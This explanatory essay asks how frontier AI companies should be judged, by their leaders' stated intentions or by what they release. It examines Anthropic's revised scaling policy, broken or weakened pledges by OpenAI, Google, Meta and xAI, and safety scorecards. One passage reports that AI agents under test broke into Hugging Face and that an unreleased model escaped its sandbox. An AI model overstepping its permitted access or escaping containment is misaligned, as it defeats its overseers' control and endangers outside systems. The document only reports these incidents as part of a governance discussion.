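# Should frontier AI developers be judged by their leaders' intentions or by the capabilities they release?

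## What exactly is being judged when an AI company's leaders are judged?

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Several of their leaders say that the technology could end in catastrophe and that they build it to make it go well. Their companies also compete to build stronger models and sell access to them. Observers disagree about how much credit the leaders deserve for their aims and how much the models should count against them.

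In November 2026 that disagreement became focused on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On the 18th, a day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a three-sentence text called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI), "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of courting investors, employees and the public with "safety branding" while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its bid for power.

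About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Constantin (2026) remarked in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that these people rarely agree about AI. Campaigners for a pause signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories have a stake in the matter. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their interests don't refute the charges, but they are a reason to examine the charges themselves rather than rely on who signed.

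Constantin lists three charges from the Center's announcement. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February 2026 it weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability.) The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

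Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the Nasdaq the next morning, but he addressed a related worry, that shareholders would now push the company to cut corners. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he said in a speech reported in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and he promised to take as long as safety required. Nine days later Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quoted a spokesperson defending the company against its critics in general. The spokesperson said Anthropic had sought a "race to the top", its name for competing at the frontier to raise the whole industry's safety standards.

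Amodei had already answered a very similar set of complaints in October, when he replied to a list of nine from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both the list and the reply. The complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weakened scaling policy, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state laws. Amodei called the first four items ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He also listed decisions that had lost the company money or political favour: support for a Californian AI safety law, aggressive filtering of biological questions, and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these losses were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic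 to act as it did.

The Statement concedes in its preamble that Anthropic's rivals are running the same race, but it singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The complaint is therefore about a gap between portrayal and conduct. A company that had never professed any concern for safety could do everything Anthropic has done without creating such a gap, so grading developers on the gap alone would give the best marks to those that promise least. The gap is also probably not unique to Anthropic. NPR reported that in the same week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the race among developers "a bad thing" and asked for more caution. Yet Fortune (2026) had reported in September that OpenAI was already training a model well beyond the strongest it had released.

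### What counts as a release

That unreleased OpenAI model shows why the word "release" should be used carefully. A capability is anything a model can do, for good or ill, regardless of what its maker wants it used for. A model has its capabilities once its training ends, but the developer decides in stages who can use them.

At first only the company's own staff use the model, to test it, write code and, increasingly, build its successor. This internal deployment is not a release, since nobody outside has access, but it still matters a good deal. Among other things, Calvin complained that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, and that a second, weaker safety framework the company had written contains no binding rules about internal use.

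A release begins when people outside the company can use the model, and the smallest releases go only to selected partners. For example, a developer might first give a model that is good at breaking into computers to a few security firms, so that they can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. The developer knows who the users are, can hold them to a contract and can quickly end the arrangement.

The next stage is general access, usually paid, through an app or an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model. Millions of people may then use the model, but it stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts, add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can also offer customers a more restricted version than the one its staff use. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, traces how Anthropic held back its strongest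 model on safety grounds and later released a version of it.

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, gives up control of the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they ask, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. If the developer later discovers a dangerous capability, it cannot recall the copies. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), open-weight models are cheaper and more flexible for users but harder to control after release, and Chinese developers dominate the category. OpenAI and Google both depend on closed models for their business, but they signed an open letter against restricting open weights. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

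Saying that a company "released" a model leaves out much of what matters in judging the company. Giving twelve vetted partners access to a capability is a very different act from offering it for public download. Each time a company expands access, it also makes a separate decision, and the people who had good reasons for the first may have worse reasons for the next.

### Four verdicts on one decision

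Even when the facts about a release are known, at least four questions remain, and public argument about AI companies constantly switches between them.

Judging an AI executive can mean judging whether her act was permissible, meaning that someone in her position may do it. The next executive with a similar model needs to know this. Whether she is blameworthy is a separate question, because it depends on what she knew, what she wanted and what she could have done instead. Judging her character means looking at more than one decision and considering what sort of person makes decisions like hers over the years. To decide how far to trust her, others have to settle how much power to leave with her, and how closely to check her, from now on.

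An invented case shows how all four differ. A company called Tern has trained a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in hospital software. Its chief executive, Marta Quill, has twice in eight years held back a profitable model because her testers were uneasy. Tern's rules require her to read the full test report before she signs a release. This time, tired and late for a flight, she signs without opening it. The report turns out to be clean. The safeguards had held, and outside testers had agreed. Over the following months, hospitals use the model to repair hundreds of flaws, and attackers gain nothing they did not already have.

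Releasing the model was permissible, since anyone who had read the report would have released it. Quill still deserves blame, because for all she knew she was exposing hospitals to attack, and it was luck that she was not. Her character is a separate question, and one careless evening set against eight careful years is weak evidence that she is a careless person. A health regulator should nevertheless trust Tern's signature less than before, because the regulator has learned that Tern can release a model based on a report its chief executive has not read. Requiring a second signature would fix that equally well whatever Quill's character.

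A reader may object to the first verdict. On some views, permissibility depends on the agent's evidence, so a gamble with hospitals is wrong even when it turns out well. Part of the answer is that Quill did two things. She signed a document without reading it, which is impermissible, and she released a model that was fit for release. But the objection has force, and it also arises in the reverse case. Suppose Quill reads every page, but a contractor has forged the results so skilfully that no reasonable check would have caught the forgery, and hospitals are harmed. If permissibility depends on the facts, she acted impermissibly but is blameless. If it depends on her evidence, the release was permissible but still a disaster. On either view, the harm doesn't settle whether she is to blame.

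It can also be reasonable to trust an executive who lacks good character. One who cares only about money may be perfectly reliable when she faces heavy fines and inspectors are in the building. Her neighbours could sensibly let her run the plant even though they would not call her good.

The Statement's three sentences contain all four verdicts. To call someone reckless is to blame them for knowingly taking a risk without good reason. The passage about branding is an attack on the company's honesty, and so on its character. "Not a safe AI company" is advice about trust, timed for people deciding whether to buy shares. The charge that the company is racing to build something it calls dangerous suggests that the racing itself is impermissible. The signatories do not argue this last point in so short a text, and they could hardly have done so together, since some of them want AI built as fast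 as possible.

Nate Soares, a signatory and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes at greater length in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He separates the morality of building the technology from the conduct of those who build it more clearly. He says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if one expects to do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the job has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic's leaders are failing in that duty by the standards of their own worldview.

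### Intention, motive, foresight and stated aim

Talk of what leaders "mean to do" also blurs four different things. A leader's intention is what she aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. A foreseen side effect is a result she expects but does not aim at. Her motive is what moves her to have that aim, such as concern for patients, ambition or dislike of a rival, and she often has several motives at once. Her stated aim is what she tells other people she is aiming at.

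At Tern, Quill sells access to the model to raise money for further research. She intends both the research, which is her end, and the sales, which are her means. She also expects a few criminals to subscribe. A rough test of whether she intends a result is whether her plan would fail without it. Her plan would fail without paying customers but would go better without criminals, so the criminals' access is a foreseen side effect. According to its press release, Tern exists to make hospitals safer. That may be Quill's end, a welcome by-product, or only marketing.

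By the same test, Anthropic intends its most powerful models as a means of carrying out its strategy, which its defenders do not always acknowledge. Amodei told Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are far more effective when the company pursuing it is at the frontier, so by his own account the plan fails unless Anthropic builds frontier models. Anthropic therefore cannot describe them as a regrettable side effect of caring about safety. It foresees, but does not intend, that people will misuse the models and that a rival will speed up in response. NPR reports that in the prospectus for its share sale, the company told investors there was no assurance its safeguards would prove adequate. Under the doctrine of double effect, a merely foreseen harm can be easier to justify than an intended one, but the philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects the doctrine.

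A leader's intentions can also differ from the company's. Amodei has aims in the ordinary sense, while Anthropic, with more than five thousand employees, has them only to the extent that its people and procedures steer it in some direction. A chief executive may sincerely want to slow down while the company's contracts, pay and sales targets push it to continue. Courts have their own ways of dividing responsibility between leaders and companies, and California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may raise such questions.

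### Mill and Kant on the act and the agent

Philosophers have long distinguished judging an act from judging the person who does it. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this distinction in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he wrote that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action, "though much with the worth of the agent". Someone who saves a person from drowning does what is right, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. For Mill, an act is right in so far as it tends to promote happiness, and the hope of a reward does not make the rescue less useful.

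J. Llewelyn Davies, a clergyman, objected to Mill that a rescue is not right if a tyrant saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him. Mill replied, in a footnote to the second edition of *Utilitarianism*, that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant intends a different act from an ordinary rescuer, because pulling the man out is only the first step of something far worse. Mill wrote that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, and that the motive makes no difference to it unless it changes what the agent does.

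On Mill's reasoning, an AI leader's motives, such as warmth towards humanity or greed, don't change whether a release is right or wrong, but what she plans to do next does count. A company that sells a model to pay for training self-improving AI is therefore doing something different from a company that sells an identical model and intends to stop there.

Immanuel Kant seems to take the opposite approach. The first section of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) opens by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and self-control are valuable, but they make a villain more dangerous. A good will keeps its worth even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything.

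Kant offers little excuse to a leader who merely meant well. He says a good will requires a person to use every means in her power, not just to wish. A good end also doesn't justify every way of pursuing it, because Kant tests the principle on which a person acts by asking whether she could will that everyone act on it. In a late essay, for example, he notoriously denied that one may lie to a murderer even to save a friend.

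Kant's example of the shopkeeper fits the AI industry closely. The shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price, children included, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His customers get fair prices and he does what duty requires, but for Kant his action has no moral worth. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If that works, the other developers will be like the shopkeeper, careful because carelessness loses customers. That could satisfy someone who wants to know whether the public is safe, but it would reveal very little about whether the executives are good people.

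Mill and Kant disagree about what makes an act right, but neither thinks that meaning well is enough.

### What the leaders might be judged on

One proposal is to judge leaders by their aims. They will make thousands of decisions that no outsider sees, about models more capable than any that now exist, and their real aims will shape those decisions more than any rule will. Amodei appealed to be judged this way in his pledge at the Nasdaq. The weakness of this approach is that the public hears only the aims leaders state and has to infer their real ones.

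Judging leaders by conduct relies only on what people can observe, such as promises kept or broken, money spent on safeguards, laws supported or opposed, and models released. In October, Calvin and Amodei both argued this way, each with his own list of actions. Amodei maintained that his list far outweighed Calvin's, but nobody has a standard for comparing the two.

A stricter measure would be based only on the capabilities a company releases. It would apply the same standard to Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, so two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same way would get the same mark. Nobody would need to work out a chief executive's intentions or add up good deeds. But the measure would leave out models used only inside a company, and it would need some way to count the hospitals a model protects as well as those it endangers.

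Others would judge by likely effects, including effects on what rivals do. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. That forecast could be right even if Anthropic has the best intentions in the industry. Amodei's case for the race to the top is also a forecast about Anthropic's strategy, but he expects the effects to be good.

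Finally, one might use different measures for different verdicts. The likely effects of a release might determine whether it was permissible, and a leader's knowledge and aims might determine whether she is to blame for it. Her conduct over many years might show her character, and that conduct together with the pressures on her might show how far to trust her. Mill's remark about motive already follows this approach. Its defenders would have to explain why each measure belongs with its verdict, and what a regulator should do when the verdicts conflict and there is only one licence to grant or refuse.

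## What have the leaders promised, and what have their companies done?

Promises are the most useful part of the record for judging AI leaders by their conduct, because the leaders made them before they knew how hard they would be to keep. Frontier developers have published many since 2018. Some specify what the company would do and under what conditions, so outsiders could check later. Others express only a hope, which a company can hardly break. Most disputes concern statements in between, which led people to expect something that the company later denied having promised.

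### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI made the more specific promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

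OpenAI has never invoked this clause, and it is hard to show that the company should have. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If OpenAI had believed that forecast, and had thought Anthropic was careful and well placed to build such systems, the clause might well have applied. But OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor is close and safety-conscious, so it can always decide that the conditions haven't been met.

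OpenAI handled its first well-known release decision better, giving its reasons and releasing the model in public stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers mocked the caution. The episode is only modest evidence of how OpenAI behaves under pressure, because it had no commercial product to delay in 2019.

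By July 2023 OpenAI had ChatGPT, and its promises had become harder to keep. That month it announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years. Because the amount was fixed at the 2023 level, the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. The team apparently never received even that amount. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI disbanded the team, and the magazine Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups, and Altman agreed that the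 company had a lot more to do, but neither explained what had happened to the 20%.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A new clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause doesn't contradict the 2018 Charter, which dealt with a careful competitor rather than a careless one. But it does show that OpenAI, which had once planned for dropping out of a race, was now planning to keep up.

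OpenAI also changed its corporate form. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. In 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, who returned five days later. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's board. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, sued over its turn to profit. OpenAI has said throughout that building AGI takes far more capital than donors would give. This is probably true, but it also means that OpenAI is now constrained by the need for a financial return, which its founders had said it would not be.

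### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the idea was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which Anthropic didn't exist. It was less clear how fast the company should advance AI to do that. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most of the common tests.

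In these published statements, Anthropic expressed a wish and described what it had done so far, but made no commitment. Some people who talked to its staff came away with a stronger impression. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls confronting Anthropic employees about an apparently broken promise not to push capabilities forward, and says many of them denied that the company had broken any such promise. Another commenter wrote that early investors had believed Amodei when he told them Anthropic would not advance the frontier.

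T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a person can wrong others by giving them false expectations, even if she promised nothing. Someone who has reason to think that others will lose by relying on her should take care not to mislead them about what she will do. If she already has, she should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, such as warning them. A promise adds a duty to do what she promised, unless the other person releases her. On this view, even if Anthropic is right that it never promised to stay behind the frontier, it could still have wronged investors or recruits if its leaders knew they were counting on it to do so. Whether the leaders knew depends on private conversations, which the participants remember differently.

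Anthropic's current strategy depends on being at the frontier. Amodei concedes "a real tension" in this strategy, because being ahead also accelerates the field.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published something much closer to a promise, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If it didn't, it had to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outruns the company's safety procedures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research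 institute GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed.

Anthropic changed the rules several times before it dropped the pause. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, according to the dated history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated thieves on its own staff. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that level. Anthropic called the change to the standard minor, and it may have been sensible too, but it's uncomfortable to see a company adjust a standard just before having to meet it.

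On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it drops the requirement to pause alone. Anthropic instead publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

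Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The company had found that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Governments had moved slowly and given priority to competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to meet the higher safety levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that describes protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

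Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it more bluntly. He had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devise such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted policies that would push companies to work harder on safeguards and give regulators something to copy. He thinks the old policy did push Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. But its higher levels would have required either a pause, perhaps of years, or a huge effort on security, and he believes a careful company does no good by stopping while others continue. He also points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors did not adopt similar commitments. If people thought the company had made a commitment it could not change, he adds, Anthropic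 is responsible for that impression.

His critics said it was more than an impression. The commenter who had asked about capabilities said that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, often to contrast it with vaguer statements about the frontier. The same commenter argued that a company that can change a commitment at any time hasn't committed to anything. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Some commenters thought his financial interest in the company deserved more attention than it was getting.

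Karnofsky's appeal to escape clauses is the strongest part of his case. METR's 2023 proposal did allow a developer to carry on if less careful competitors were rushing ahead. But the developer would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause, that its scaling was no longer safe and that its own systems were part of an immediate catastrophic danger. Anthropic dropped the pause without any such declaration because it does not think today's risk is that high. Karnofsky now considers METR's language too dire. He may be right about the evidence, but the duty to make this embarrassing admission was the main safeguard against the escape clause making the rule meaningless, and that safeguard has been lost.

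Even critics gave Anthropic some credit for candour. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially breaking a commitment is more honest than quietly breaking it later or changing the policy right before a release. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews.

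### Google, Meta and Musk

Google's clearest promise was unconditional. In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead". Someone who agrees with them could say that the 2018 pledge was a mistake, but employees who stayed because of it had no warning that it depended on the state of the world.

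Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Mark Zuckerberg's best-known commitment was to release Meta's models with open weights. He made it in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which argued that open weights were safer because more people could scrutinise them. A few months earlier, though, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would keep a model closed if its capabilities changed in kind and opening it seemed irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory,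 without the weights. People who worry about misuse should probably welcome this, though it is a retreat from what he had told developers. The decision is weak evidence of his motives, because caution and the wish to earn back an enormous investment both favour closed models.

Musk promised less than the other leaders and changed course faster. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the date on the letter. He announced the company in July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He thought a "maximally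 curious" AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

His explanation is consistent, since a person can favour a pause for everybody and still decline to pause alone. Karnofsky reasons similarly. xAI's next actions are harder to defend. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI produced a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4.

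### What the Chinese developers promise

The leaders of the Chinese open-weight companies have said less about danger and more about openness. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and would not close its models, because a strong technical community mattered more. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's goal is artificial superintelligence. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the strongest closed.

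In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, which included testing models for dangerous behaviour and being open about the models' limits. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments, which called for it to publish a safety framework by February 2025. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of the three has published a framework, so Zhipu has broken that promise. DeepSeek did publish safety tests of R1, eight months after it made the model available to download.

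The companies usually say they follow the government's rules, and Chinese law does require security assessments and registration for many public AI services. The Index reviewers called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That criticism of the companies' ambition seems fair, but a company that obeys a regulator is at least accountable to it. DeepSeek is also an awkward case for anyone who judges leaders by whether they keep their word, because its founder said he would give the models away and has done so.

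### The calls to slow down, and what followed

In the second half of 2026, several leaders began promising to slow down. OpenAI acted before it had asked anyone else to. In July, AI agents that it was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that incident and early signs that the company's coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards even during development. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment for testing it. In this case at least, a voluntary framework seems to have had some influence on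 what a company did.

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the whole industry to slow down. The same day, the company reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The Verge then reported a further halt to training and testing of OpenAI's top models from 20 September, if SnipVote's machine-written digest, *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), summarises the report correctly.

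The call that drew the most attention, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), came between those dates. It proposed that developers take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had begun to build its own successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He still thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

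His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and limits to the pace, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk, who rarely agree, both supported the call.

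Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei was calling for restraint while winning the race. Karpf agreed with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asked why the companies should police themselves. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House called super intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

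The companies were still working out what pacing would mean. In October, Altman took his staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. OpenAI and Anthropic took most of the steps that followed. Altman had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that it is a pilot for the full version, but for now OpenAI appears to have met only the weaker commitment.

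OpenAI also published figures about its training, though not the texts it trains on. For 13 models since GPT-3.5, it gave the log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Outsiders need figures like these to check whether a company has kept a promise to slow down.

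Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A few weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. The delay was brief, but Anthropic acted alone, nine months after it stopped promising to pause on its own.

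Press reports disagreed about what Anthropic delayed. The ABC story, by the Associated Press, describes a delay to training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote for CNN that the company had paused general release, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also described a delay to release. These could be separate measures. The distinction matters because a company that holds back a release can still deploy the model internally, whereas a delay to training postpones the capability itself.

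Alongside the delay, Amodei proposed legislation that included mandatory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Investors reacted more favorably, and Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay.

### What the scorecards measure

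Two groups have tried to put such records on a common scale. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades nine companies twice a year, hoping that publicity will counteract the pressure to put profit first. For its July 2026 edition, it used public documents and a survey of the companies to gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then graded each area against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the Institute averaged their grades.

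Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose to fourth. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index but no AI firm earns* lists failing scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek. No company did better than a C- on existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

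The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone, sometimes by making them depend on what competitors do. They said that leaders' reassuring words at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They did not name Anthropic, whose critics accuse it of the same mismatch, but they did ask it to reverse the change to its scaling policy.

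The grades are a better guide to a company's published practices than to the danger of its models. Companies that answer the survey and document their procedures give the reviewers more to credit. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition. The Institute does not publish individual reviewers' grades, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and all the steps towards pacing. The Institute also campaigns for slower development, which may influence its grades. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but its failing grade for xAI does not suggest much favour towards him.

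In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about dangerous capabilities and protect unreleased weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights.

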